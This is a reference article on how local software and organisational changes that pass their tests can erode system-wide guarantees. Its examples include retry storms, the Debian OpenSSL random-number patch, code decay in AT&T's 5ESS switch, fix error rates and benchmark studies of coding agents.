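# Local repairs that erode system-wide guarantees in software and organisations

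## Local changes, system-wide guarantees and the gap between them

People usually change large programs and organisations piece by piece rather than replacing them all at once. A programmer fixes a bug, or a manager relaxes a rule. A local change like this is an edit, repair or rule change to one part of a system, judged by its effect on that part. It usually has to pass a local check, such as an automatic test, a colleague's review or a manager's signature. A system-wide guarantee is a property that only the system as a whole can have, such as a website staying up or an aircraft being able to fly after losing any one part. A change can pass every local check and still weaken such a guarantee. Investigators have found this pattern in cryptography, telephone switches, spacecraft and airliners, and more recently in code that AI systems write.

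In an online shop, for example, the page in the customer's browser requests an order history from a front-end server, which queries a back-end server, which queries a database. Requests occasionally fail for temporary reasons, so the programmers responsible for each layer add a sensible rule to retry a failed request up to three times. Their test makes one request fail and confirms that the next attempt succeeds. The test passes, and on most days the shop becomes more dependable.

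Then one busy evening the database starts to refuse requests because it has too many. The browser makes four attempts, each of which sets off four from the front end, each of which sets off four from the back end, so one click can put 64 attempts (4 × 4 × 4) on a database that was already failing. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on keeping large services running, gives this example. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers with three tries each, which multiplies the load by 243. The overload can continue even after traffic falls. In another of Google's examples, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. The rejected requests are retried alongside the new ones, so the excess grows every second. Cutting the traffic to 9,000 may not be enough to stop it.

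Every programmer's test in this story was correct. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who works on accident prevention, would attribute the gap to emergence. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) argues that safety and security arise from the way parts interact, so examining the parts one at a time cannot reveal them. Leveson also separates safety from reliability. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but it is safe only in the desert. Most tests of a single component measure something closer to reliability than to safety.

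### Repositories, test suites and coding agents

Programmers keep a program in a repository, which stores all its files and a record of every change to them. A programmer saves a set of edits as a commit, then opens a pull request to ask the people in charge to accept one or more commits. Most repositories also contain a test suite, a set of small programs that run parts of the main program on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A change causes a regression when it breaks something that used to work. A good suite will often catch regressions, but it doesn't check behaviour that nobody wrote a test for.

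A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs code in a repository over many steps with little human input. A language model does the reasoning, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) stresses that much else determines the result, including what the agent can see, which tools and permissions it has, and which checks its work must pass before anyone accepts it. A better model can still fail if these are poorly designed.

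Agents now make a large share of local changes. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents drafted 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March.

### Four ways to pass the check and lose the guarantee

The grouping here is this reference's own, and a single failure often belongs in more than one place.

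The simplest possibility is that no check covers the guarantee. People write tests for what a change should do, but a guarantee is usually about what should stay the same. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that agents seldom test for what should stay unchanged. In one task, a function that handles incoming mail had lost all its code and just returned zero. GPT-5.4's tests for it still passed because they used a scenario in which zero was the right answer.

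*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that in 75.3% of all failed runs, the agent had either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a convenient stand-in. On tasks that no model completed, 32.4% of failures came from components that held conflicting versions of the same information, compared with 2.6% on tasks that some models solved. A patch to one component can work as intended and still leave that conflict in place.

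*FeatureArc* (2026), which has agents develop a program's features in stages, found that an agent's own final test was a weak guide to whether its code would pass a hidden set of tests. In a comparison of runs of the same stage of the same task, 52.9% passed the hidden tests when the agent's own test passed, against 47.9% when it failed. The agents wrote these tests for themselves, and a mature project's own suite ought to be a better guide.

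Other guarantees fail only when several changes or conditions combine. The retry rule does no harm on a quiet evening, and it does much less harm on a busy one if only one layer uses it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described the same pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. In his account, extra equipment, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, time pressure and a transfer to a harbour with a different berth all came from different people, who were each trying to save costs in their own area and could not see the whole system. Where a system has several defences, breaching one has no immediate visible effect, so whether a shortcut is safe depends on what other people have already done to the other defences. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for an accident that arises when failures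 interact unexpectedly in a complex, tightly coupled system.

A change can also use up part of a safety margin, the distance between how people operate a system and the point at which it fails. In a sizing problem from Google's chapter, each cluster of servers breaks above 5,000 requests a second, and the peak load is 19,000. Four clusters can carry that, so an operator who wants to survive the loss of any two needs six. Suppose the operator then adds new features, each of which brings 150 more requests a second at the peak. Each feature passes its load test, because six clusters can carry 30,000. With the seventh feature, the peak reaches 20,050, and four clusters can carry only 20,000. The service runs as well as it did before, but it can no longer survive losing two clusters at the peak, and probably nobody will notice until that happens.

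Such changes can add up over time. Rasmussen compared people's everyday adjustments to the random motion of gas molecules. In his account, management also pushes steadily towards lower cost and workers towards less effort, so the adjustments are likely to move systematically towards the boundary of safe operation. Drift into failure is slow movement towards an accident through small decisions that each looked reasonable at the time.

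Finally, a local change may make later changes harder. Technical debt is the extra work that a change for a present need adds to later work, and, as *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) points out, it is a problem only for people who plan to change the system again. Architecture erosion is the growing gap between a program's intended structure and its actual one. *Understanding software architecture erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021) notes that erosion can have an "incubation period" during which the program still performs well. A developer quoted in *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021) said that erosion makes each new user-visible feature harder to add without damaging something else.

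*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case in which a human developer and an agent each completed the same repair task. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. After further changes to the program, an unrelated task worked on the developer's version, but 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version because the code referred to names that were no longer defined. The agent had fixed the symptoms covered by the tests but left a module-wide requirement unmet.

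### How small chances add up

If each accepted change has a small, independent chance *p* of breaking a guarantee that no check covers, the guarantee survives *n* changes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an illustrative *p* of 0.1%, the chance that it is still intact is about 37% after 1,000 changes and about 0.005% after 10,000. The chance falls to 50% after 693 changes, which a busy project that accepts 100 a day reaches within a week. If every change were ten times safer, the chance would still fall to about 37% after 10,000 changes.

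*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) provides a rough real-world counterpart. It tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real repositories. The agents could complete most of the requests individually, but they completed only about half of the chains, and fewer than two in five without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. If the twenty steps were independent, a clean record in 40% of chains would correspond to a failure rate of about 4.5% per request. Tests detected these failures, so this rate is not an estimate of *p*, but the results do show how a good success rate on single tasks becomes a poor one over a sequence.

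The survival calculation leaves out repair. Because people find and fix faults, it is more useful to estimate how many faults a running system contains at a given moment. In a steady state, that number is the rate at which new faults arrive times the average time it takes to find and fix one. This is Little's law from queueing theory, which operators also apply to servers. In Google's chapter, 1,000 requests a second that take 0.1 seconds each keep 100 threads busy, where a thread is a worker that handles one request at a time.

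With 100 changes a day and *p* at 0.1%, one new fault appears every ten days on average. If people take 100 days on average to discover a fault and then fix it at once, the system has about 10 faults at any time. At 1,000 changes a day, with the same discovery time, it has about 100. To keep the number at 10, people would have to find faults in 10 days on average.

Repair on this scale limits the number of faults but does little to raise the chance of having none. If every fault takes exactly 100 days to find, the guarantee is intact today only if none of the last 10,000 changes broke it, and the probability of that is again 0.005%. Most unrepaired faults will be latent, meaning that they are present in the running system but have caused no harm so far, and many may never cause any.

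A sudden increase in the pace of change also takes a while to show up in bug reports. Suppose the rate rises overnight from 100 changes a day to 1,000, and every fault still takes exactly 100 days to surface. For the first hundred days people will go on finding one fault every ten days, while the number of undiscovered faults in the system climbs from 10 to 100.

Faults may take much longer than a hundred days to find. For vulnerabilities, the faults that an attacker can exploit, GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) put the typical time to discovery at 218 weeks, but warned that its method probably overstates the delay. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) examined 201 vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries and found a median lifetime of 1,527 days, almost the same as GitHub's figure. This median is a lower bound because undiscovered faults can't be dated.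 If one new fault appeared every ten days and faults took that long to find on average, there would be about 150 undiscovered faults at any time.

*2020 State of the Octoverse* infers that, if programmers introduce vulnerabilities at a constant rate, the rate of discovery lags well behind the rate of introduction. Strictly, this doesn't follow, because in a steady state people find as many vulnerabilities per day as they introduce, however long each one goes undetected. The delay determines how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered at any given time.

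### Where the assumptions fail

Neither rate is constant. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports a sixfold rise in commits in one year, to 7.4 billion a month. *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) reported in August that the new peak in traffic had caused "capacity failures" and an outage at GitHub. These totals cover the whole site, and the pace of change in any one program may have risen much less.

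Discovery is changing too, though the direction is less clear. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that the average lifespan of vulnerabilities in open-source packages had grown by 85%. Part of such a rise could be good news, because a push to find old faults raises the average age of the faults found. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Faster discovery reduces the number of remaining vulnerabilities only if defenders find them before attackers do and fix them.

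A steady average can still mislead, because the slowest cases dominate it. If 95 of every 100 faults were found in 10 days and the other five in 2,000, the average would be about 110 days, and the slow ones would make up more than nine-tenths of the standing faults at any moment.

The assumption that failures are independent is weaker. In *FeatureArc*, 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests, but only 24.5% did so when the previous stage had failed. In 94.9% of stages after a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. Some of this may reflect hard tasks, which produce repeated failures without one causing the next. Either way, the failures cluster, and clustering makes it more likely that a system has no breaks at all. If breaks still average one per 1,000 changes but arrive in bursts of ten, the chance of getting through 1,000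 changes without a break rises from 37% to about 90%, while the remaining tenth of systems get ten breaks or more.

Combinations of changes have the opposite effect. If it takes a pair of changes to do the damage, the risk depends on the number of pairs, and 1,000 changes contain about 500,000 pairs while 10,000 contain about 50 million. If one pair in a million is harmful, a guarantee has a 61% chance of surviving the first 1,000 changes and practically no chance of surviving 10,000. A safety margin does not fit the formula at all. In the example of the six clusters, the first six features leave the guarantee intact and the seventh is certain to break it. Technical debt and erosion would gradually raise *p* as the program ages.

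Rasmussen objected more generally to treating accidents as runs of independent bad luck. He read court reports on disasters including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge as evidence that the organisations had moved systematically towards an accident under pressure to cut costs. If that is right, a value of *p* from an organisation's calmer years would have been far too low by the time of the accident.

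## Debian's OpenSSL patch: a silenced warning and predictable keys

From September 2006 to May 2008, computers running Debian, a free version of the Linux operating system, generated cryptographic keys that a stranger could guess. The cause was a local change meant to silence a warning. Debian's maintainer disabled two lines in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption, and one of them had put randomness into the keys.

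These keys come in pairs. The owner shares the public key and keeps the private key secret. A computer creates both from random numbers, so anyone who can reproduce those numbers can reproduce the private key. Security therefore depends on the numbers being unpredictable.

### The warning, the question and the reply

Valgrind is a tool that watches a running program and reports mistakes in how it uses memory. One such mistake is reading uninitialised memory, which the program has reserved but not yet written to and may still hold leftover data. Programs that used OpenSSL triggered so many warnings about this that developers had trouble spotting real faults. Richard Kettlewell reported the problem on 19 April 2006 in Debian's *Bug#363516* (2006).

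Cox (2008) writes in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* that Kettlewell proposed a correct fix. The maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, reasoned that because the warnings came from several callers, the fault must lie in the code they shared. On 1 May he quoted two lines of that code on an OpenSSL mailing list and suggested disabling both, but added, "I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). He guessed that the generator might receive less randomness.

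Someone with an OpenSSL address replied "Not much" and favoured removing the lines "if it helps with debugging". A second person reported that OpenSSL's build option PURIFY already stopped the warnings. That option disables only one of the two lines, so the second reply was a clue that the other could stay.

Debian closed the bug report on 14 May 2006. Debian's security advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), dates the first vulnerable version to 17 September 2006. The fault reached Debian's stable release in April 2007, and Ubuntu and other systems that reuse Debian's packages also distributed it. Luciano Bello discovered the fault, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008.

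### What the two lines did

OpenSSL's generator keeps a pool of internal data, mixes unpredictable inputs into it and calculates its output from the result. The pool starts as all zeros, so the same inputs in the same order always produce the same output.

Programs use the generator through two functions. `RAND_add` mixes data from a buffer (a block of memory) into the pool. The data might come from `/dev/random`, the operating system's source of randomness. `RAND_bytes` fills a buffer with random output. Both functions contained the same line, `MD_Update(&m,buf,j)`, which mixes the buffer's contents into the pool.

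In `RAND_bytes`, that line mixed in whatever the buffer held before the function filled it. This added little or no randomness, and OpenSSL did not depend on it. In `RAND_add`, the same line mixed in a buffer that held the actual randomness. Valgrind sometimes gave a warning there too, because OpenSSL passed the whole buffer even when fresh data had filled only part of it. Disabling the line discarded the fresh data along with the uninitialised bytes.

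After the change, a program that created a key went through these steps:

1. It started with a pool of zeros.
2. It read unpredictable bytes from the operating system and passed them to `RAND_add`.
3. `RAND_add` mixed in the number of bytes but not the bytes themselves. It still raised its running estimate of how much randomness the pool held.
4. `RAND_bytes` found the estimate high enough, mixed in the number of bytes requested and the program's process number, and produced its output.

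OpenSSL did check for a lack of randomness, as `RAND_bytes` returns an error if the estimate of the pool's entropy is too low. But the estimate counted the data that callers offered to the pool, so the check passed even though none of that data went in.

Linux gives each running program a process number. OpenSSL mixes this number in because a program can split into two copies with identical pools, which would otherwise produce the same "random" numbers. The byte counts and the order of calls hardly change between runs of a program, so on a given type of machine the process number was almost the only input that still varied.

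Debian left the harmless line disabled after the repair, and this had a small effect. In *Valgrind patch leftovers*, a later exchange on a Debian mailing list, a user complained that two copies of a program got identical random bytes if they received the same process number at different times. This happened on Debian but not on two other Linux systems. Roeckx replied that a program should add fresh randomness after it forks. The leftover data had apparently protected programs that failed to do so.

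### How few keys were possible

Linux then numbered processes from 0 to 32,767 by default. The core of the operating system uses 0, which leaves 32,767 numbers for programs. A program such as `ssh-keygen`, which makes keys for logging in to remote computers over the SSH protocol, could therefore create only 32,767 different keys of a given type and length on one machine architecture, and choosing a longer key did not raise that limit.

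The architecture matters because OpenSSL mixes in the process number as raw bytes, and processors differ in how they store it. The Debian Wiki counts three variants, which gives 98,301 possible streams of random numbers. In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) studied the keys of web servers. They also had to allow for a file called `.rnd`, which OpenSSL's command-line tools read if it exists. The bug made the file's contents irrelevant, but its presence changed the sequence of calls. When the file was missing, the sequence also depended on the version of OpenSSL. They generated 32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 keys for each key length.

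An attacker could do the same in hours or days, and then look up the private key for any weak public key. Guessing a login key would also be quick, since 32,767 attempts take about 55 minutes at an illustrative ten a second.

### Why ordinary tests passed

Each weak key was valid. It encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, and a healthy generator could in principle have produced it. The patch had changed the set of keys from which the generator chose. No check covered the guarantee, which is the simplest of the four ways to lose one, and testing a single key could not have revealed the fault unless the tester already had a list of the weak ones.

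Testing more output from the same run would not have helped either. Cox pointed out that the generator would have passed any randomness test he could imagine running on a single process. The numbers looked random, but another computer had a good chance of producing the same ones.

If every process number were equally likely, 214 keys from different machines of the same kind would have had a slightly better than even chance of including a duplicate. An administrator who made 214 keys in a row on one machine would probably have seen none, because Linux assigns process numbers in sequence and reuses them only after running through the whole range.

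One administrator noticed the duplicate keys in 2007. Ryan Finnie's *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes a web-hosting business where more than half of the virtual servers running the new Debian release had the same SSH host key, which identifies a server to its users. A script had set up each server in the same way, so the key-making program usually received the same process number. When Finnie tried to reproduce the problem, he first ran extra commands, such as ones to look around the system. These changed the process number, and the duplicates disappeared. Finnie replaced the keys but did not report the problem.

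Bello also found the fault by accident, when he generated many prime numbers, which are used to make some keys, and got repeats. The process number had been included to prevent one kind of repetition, but it probably delayed the discovery by making another kind harder to see. Cox argued that without it the output would have been completely deterministic, and somebody would likely have noticed before the stable release.

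In hindsight, at least two tests would have caught the bug, though Cox could not think of a plausible one. A reader of his article suggested generating 100,000 keys. If a new process makes each key under the same conditions, some keys must repeat, because there are only 32,767 possibilities. A quicker test would run the same program twice, force both runs to use the same process number and compare the output. The broken generator would produce identical output both times, which a working one would not. But someone would first have had to think of checking that separate runs differ.

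### How slowly the weak keys disappeared

Keys generated by an affected version remained weak after the code was fixed, so Weimer advised users to recreate them all. Using a strong DSA key on an affected machine could also reveal it, because the signature method DSA needs a fresh secret random number for each signature. Edge (2008) noted in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* that servers that had never run Debian were also at risk if a user had copied a weak public key onto them for logging in.

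Yilek and colleagues measured the recovery among web servers. They started with 59,100 addresses that had recently exchanged encrypted traffic with people on a university network in San Diego. From 17 May 2008, four days after the announcement, they contacted each server about once a day for 173 days and compared its public key with their list of weak keys. Of the 51,838 servers that answered at least once, 751 (about 1.5%) had a weak key.

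By the end, 507 of these servers had a strong key, 206 still had a weak one and 38 had stopped responding. The 206 are 27% of the total, although the paper's abstract gives 30%. Some servers shared a certificate, the document that ties a public key to a website's name. If servers with the same certificate count as one, the owners had fixed only 241 of 473, or about half.

Earlier studies of serious software vulnerabilities had typically found that administrators fixed half of the affected machines within 10 to 20 days, and that the pace then dropped sharply. Replacement of the weak Debian keys was slow at first and continued for more than five months. One likely reason is that, besides updating the software, administrators had to create a new key and usually obtain a new certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites. Some weak keys probably disappeared only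 because their certificates expired.

Certificate authorities did not always catch weak keys. Yilek and colleagues saw 34 cases in which a new certificate still had a weak key, including 16 in which the same authority had renewed a certificate for the same weak key. Another 22 servers switched from a strong key to a weak one during the survey.

The study missed repairs made in the first four days, and its list may have omitted keys created with unusual settings. Its sample also favoured busy sites. Only about 2% of its certificates were self-signed, meaning no outside authority had vouched for them, compared with 44% in a scan of random addresses. Owners of self-signed certificates replaced weak keys at about 0.4 times the rate of others, so recovery across the internet was probably slower than in the study.

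Thousands of administrators had still not replaced their weak keys five years after the announcement. Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, cites a 2013 survey that found such keys on 31,111 SSH servers, or 0.34% of those with RSA keys. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1.5% of web servers in 2008.

### Careless patch, unclear code or poor communication

Ben Laurie, a member of the OpenSSL team, blamed Debian. In *The perils of security tools* (Laurie, 2008), he argued that distributors should send changes to a program's authors rather than patch their own copies, and should "never fix a bug you don't understand". Roeckx had admitted that he did not know what the lines did. He also had two safer options, Kettlewell's fix and the PURIFY setting.

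Laurie also wrote that the OpenSSL team would have laughed at the patch if Debian had sent it to them. But Roeckx had described the change on an OpenSSL list and received a favourable reply from an OpenSSL address. Roeckx gave line numbers without naming the functions, and the reply could have referred to either a temporary debugging version or the version everybody would use. Cox took it as approval for general use until a reader pointed out the other meaning. The Debian Wiki mostly blames a misunderstanding about which list to ask, followed by misleading answers.

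Cox thought that an OpenSSL developer would probably have caught the mistake in a proper review of the old and new code side by side. Tim Hudson's experience gives some reason to doubt this. Hudson, who used to handle vulnerability responses for various commercial security products, reported in *The actual change* (Hudson, 2008) that he missed the problem when he first read the patch, even though Debian had already announced that it was disastrous. He needed to see the whole file to understand that the two identical lines did different jobs. A reviewer in 2006 would have had less reason to look that closely.

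The harmless line had a comment saying that Purify, a tool similar to Valgrind, flagged it, while the essential line had no comment. Laurie conceded the next day that a comment elsewhere in OpenSSL, beside another deliberate use of uninitialised memory, "didn't really explain why" it was there. Unclear code seems the strongest of the three explanations, because it helps to account for both the maintainer's mistake and the careless reply. It doesn't excuse changing a random number generator without finding out what the line did. A question that named the two functions might have prevented the fault.

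## The 5ESS telephone switch: how years of changes erode a program's structure

Debian's patch broke a guarantee in a single edit. Other guarantees, such as a program being easy to change, erode over years. The program can become slow and risky to alter even though every edit passed its tests and no single edit did much harm. One of the most closely studied examples is the software of the 5ESS, a switch that AT&T built to connect telephone calls. Its developers agreed almost unanimously that the code was getting worse and becoming harder and more expensive to change. In *Does Code Decay?* (2001), Eick, Graves and colleagues tested this belief against the switch's change records.

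### Fifteen years of change records

The system had about 100 million lines of source code and about as many in supporting files. These lines filled about 5,000 modules, each a directory of related files. More than 10,000 developers had worked on it over fifteen years.

A new feature, such as call waiting, usually needed hundreds of tasks. Supervisors assigned these to developers, who carried them out as smaller "modification requests". A database recorded the date of each edit to a file, the request it belonged to and the number of lines added and deleted. Developers checked their own changes without building the whole system, and code inspections and wider tests followed.

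Eick and colleagues defined code as decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, as measured by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. Because the switch's developers had to meet fixed deadlines and quality standards, decay would show up mostly as extra work. Under this definition, correct code can be decayed. A program can also gain value while it decays, because the changes that damage it add features customers want.

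The word "should" makes the definition hard to apply. A change database doesn't record how hard a change should have been, so the researchers looked for symptoms instead.

### Signs of decay in one subsystem

The study covered one of the 5ESS's 50 or so subsystems, which had about 100 modules and 2,500 files. Some 500 people had made about 130,000 edits to it.

In a well-organised program, most changes affect only one part of the code. The share of modification requests that touched more than one file rose from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996, though even then nearly 95% touched only one file. Eick and colleagues accept that the subsystem's growth could explain part of the increase.

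They also drew a map that placed two modules close together if developers had often changed both for the same request. At the end of 1988 the map showed two distinct clusters of 11 and 26 modules. The distance between the clusters, relative to their spread, was 6.43. It fell to 3.77 a year later and to 3.56 by 1996, when the clusters were no longer visible. The original design had kept some modules almost independent of each other, and new features may have destroyed that independence. But most of the merging happened in 1989, before the steady rise in multi-file changes began, which fits poorly with the researchers' suggestion that changes touching more files may have caused the breakdown.

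A third analysis used each module's past changes to predict how many faults developers would have to fix in it over a two-year period. The best model gave every past change a weight and added up the weights for each module:

weight = e^(−0.75 × age in years) × log(lines added + lines deleted)

A change therefore loses just over half its weight each year, and a 100-line change counts twice as much as a 10-line change of the same age. Once the model included these weights, adding a module's size, its complexity or the number of developers who had worked on it did not improve the predictions. A related paper, *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (1998), also found that the history of changes was generally more useful than measurements of the code itself.

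This is good evidence that changes introduce faults, but decay is a stronger claim. The formula gives a 100-line change the same initial weight whether developers made it in the program's second year or its twelfth, so it supports a *p* above zero in the earlier survival calculation but doesn't show that *p* rises as a program ages.

The last analysis, of effort, covered only the 54 features with recorded hours of work. Features that touched more files took more work, but the model accounted for only 38% of the variation. It also implied that features with more individual edits took less work. The researchers found this puzzling and traced it to about five unusual features. They called these results suggestive rather than definitive.

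Eick and colleagues concluded that the code had decayed to some extent, but that "evidence of dramatic, widespread decay is lacking". After fifteen years, developers could still add features to the switch. The study had no second system for comparison, and working practices had changed over that time. In one of the organisations involved, developers had gone from owning particular modules to owning features, which they implemented by editing any module they needed. That change alone might have spread changes to the code over more files.

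### How one exception makes the next edit harder

Programmers had complained of this kind of damage long before the 5ESS study. In the 1970s Laszlo Belady and Meir Lehman studied large systems such as IBM's operating system OS/360 and reported, in Eick and colleagues' summary, that it was nearly impossible to add code to an aged system without introducing faults. Two of Lehman's laws state that a program in use must keep changing or become less useful, and that its complexity grows unless people work to reduce it. Fred Brooks, who managed OS/360's development, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that repairs tend to destroy a program's structure.

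In *Software Aging* (1994), the Canadian software engineer David Parnas observed that a program's designer usually has a simple concept in mind, and that people who understand that concept can find the parts they need to change. People who don't understand it make changes that contradict it, which Parnas called "ignorant surgery".

Much of the original design of the 5ESS, for example, assumed that a subscriber's telephone stays in one place, and then customers wanted mobile phones. Suppose a programmer has to make incoming calls reach a mobile phone but doesn't know how much of the code relies on the old assumption. The smallest edit that gets the call through and passes the test is to add a special case to the code that rings a phone, so that it first looks up where a mobile phone is.

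From then on, anyone who works on billing, call forwarding or emergency calls has to know both the rule and its exception. A programmer who doesn't know the exception may break mobile calls, while one who does will probably add another special case that the next programmer also has to know. Ten exceptions that can each apply independently produce 1,024 (2^10) combinations, and nobody is likely to test them all. Parnas wrote that eventually the original designers no longer understand the program, and the people who changed it never did. The documentation also falls behind, because maintainers feel they have no time to update it.

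Perry and Wolf (1992), in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, gave architecture erosion its name. They attributed it to violations of a program's architecture and compared these to removing load-bearing walls from a building. They used "architectural drift" for changes made without sensitivity to the architecture, which leave it less clear. If three programmers each write their own way of looking up a phone's location, for instance, they may break no rule, but the next person will find it harder to tell what the rule was. Drift of this kind makes later violations more likely. (Drift into failure is a different idea.)

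The gap between intended and actual structure can also widen when nobody changes the code. Li and colleagues measure erosion against the architecture that people currently want, which may differ from the one originally documented. For example, the assumption that telephones stay in one place was sound until customers began to carry them around.

The term "debt" comes from Ward Cunningham, who worked on a program for managing financial portfolios with a team that revised mature sections many times as its understanding improved. Cunningham (1992) compared shipping a first version to borrowing money in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*. The code might "work fine and be completely acceptable to the customer", but until the team rewrote it, every minute spent on code that was not quite right counted as interest. A team can take on such a debt deliberately and keep track of it. Ignorant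 surgery is harder to manage because the people doing it may not know that they have broken anything.

### How often repairs are wrong

Some repairs are themselves incorrect. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, 39% were incorrect.

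Yin and colleagues found that the people who wrote and reviewed these fixes usually did not know the code well enough. In 27% of cases, the developer had never touched the files before. The Debian maintainer was in a similar position when he disabled two lines whose purpose he did not know. The 27% is weaker evidence without a matching figure for correct fixes, since developers new to the files may have written many of those too.

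Other estimates are lower or count something different. Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, found that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs in three open-source projects. That is a share of bugs, not of fixes, so it can't be compared directly with Yin and colleagues' figures. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes an estimate by the software researcher Capers Jones that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, and that the rate has exceeded 20% in very complex and poorly structured programs. If the estimate is right, it links bad structure to a higher chance that each change does damage, a link missing from the 5ESS fault model.

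Suppose that a share *r* of fixes is wrong, and that each wrong fix leaves exactly one bug that somebody then has to fix. Clearing *N* bugs then takes *N* + *rN* + *r*²*N* + … = *N*/(1 − *r*) fixes. For 1,000 bugs, that is 1,075 fixes at Jones's 7%, 1,250 at 20%, and 1,174 to 1,323 across the range from Yin and colleagues.

This extra work is tolerable, but it grows quickly as *r* approaches 1, and at 1 it never ends. According to Parnas, observers in the industry's early years documented systems in which each correction introduced more than one new error on average. Every attempt to make such a system more reliable made it less reliable. Often the owners' only choice was to abandon the product or at least stop repairing it.

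### Causes outside the code, and what can slow the damage

A programmer who knows the design well may still take a shortcut because the deadline is tomorrow and somebody else will maintain the code. Eick and colleagues list time pressure, low morale, high staff turnover and poor communication among the causes of decay, along with unsuitable architecture and vague requirements. Li and colleagues, who reviewed 73 studies of erosion, concluded that non-technical causes deserve as much attention as technical ones. They also found that small or new programs can erode too, sometimes quickly, and that erosion can start before anyone has worked out the detailed design.

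Parnas put much of the blame on managers who care about the next deadline and who may have moved to a better job before the maintenance problems appear. He suggested that any organisation of more than a few people should have someone to review designs for how easy they will be to change. The reviewer would have the power to veto a change that saves time now but creates a great deal of work later. Some projects now use automated rules for part of this review.

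The main technical remedy is information hiding, which confines each decision that is likely to change to one small part of the program. In the telephone example, a single module would track where phones are, and billing and call forwarding would get locations from it. Adding mobile phones would then require changing that module and little else. But designers have to guess which decisions will change, and Parnas thought ageing was inevitable because, over the years, people will make changes that nobody foresaw.

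Parnas recommended treating programs that have already aged by adding structure with each new change, documenting them properly and, in bad cases, replacing whole sections. He once asked a student to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. The student had to read every routine closely and suggested some changes, and the program ended up working again. Parnas based this advice on experience rather than controlled trials.

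### Complexity and bug fixing in 1,252 Google projects

The 5ESS study covered part of one program. *Understanding Architectural Complexity, Maintenance Burden, and Developer Sentiment* (Cai, He and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,252 projects at Google, each with at least 500 files in Java or C++ and at least 20 recent contributors. It measured each project's structure once, then calculated how much of the effort spent on features and bug fixes in the previous six months had gone into features.

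One of their measures, propagation cost, is the share of possible links between files that exist, either directly or through other files. A harmless-looking edit can raise it. Suppose file A uses code from B, B from C, and C from D. That makes six links, counting indirect ones, because A depends on B, C and D, B depends on C and D, and C depends on D. A programmer working on D then needs a function that already exists in A, and reuses it instead of writing it again. This is normally good practice, and the tests pass. But the four files now form a loop in which each depends on the other three, so there are 12 links, and a change to any file could affect all the others.

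In projects with a higher propagation cost, developers devoted a smaller share of their lines of code and coding time to features rather than bug fixes. The share of lines devoted to features was also smaller in projects that had more loops among files for their size, and in projects that misused inheritance, which defines one type of object as a variant of another. The researchers tested 30 pairings of a complexity measure with an activity measure, and five remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

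One of the measures that failed was decoupling level, a score for how independently the parts of a program can change. Mo, Cai and colleagues introduced it in *Decoupling Level* (2016) because decades of research had not produced a reliable way to tell which of two designs is easier to maintain. Cai and colleagues were surprised to find no significant link between this score and any kind of maintenance activity at Google. They suspect that a framework common in Google's Java projects distorts the score.

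Cai and colleagues tested only for correlation, so their study does not establish that complexity causes bugs. A successful product gains users, who report more bugs, and its structure may also be tangled simply because it is old. Hurried bug fixes could also create some of the tangles. Following the same projects over time would be a better test of cause.

In a quarterly staff survey, developers also rated how much technical debt or overly complicated code had hindered them in the past three months. About 55% of responses each quarter were "not at all hindered", though only about a third of those invited replied. Developers felt very slightly less hindered when more of their work went into features. Going from only bug fixes to only features corresponded to a difference of about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

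### How much erosion matters

Cunningham thought that a little technical debt speeds up development if the team removes it promptly. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article for practising programmers, also accepts that there are some good reasons for taking it on. Suppose a shortcut saves ten days now and adds one day to each later change in the same code. It saves time overall if the team makes fewer than ten such changes before it retires the code. A shortcut is therefore often a sensible choice for a prototype or a feature that may fail.

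Judging whether a shortcut is worth taking requires some idea of how much extra work it will cause later, which researchers have struggled to measure. *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt* (2023) describes an attempt at Google to predict which engineers would report three kinds of debt, using 117 measurements of code and how people worked on it. Each measurement alone explained less than 1% of the variation in the engineers' answers. Models that combined them were right more than 80% of the time when they flagged a problem, but they missed at least three-quarters of the problems.

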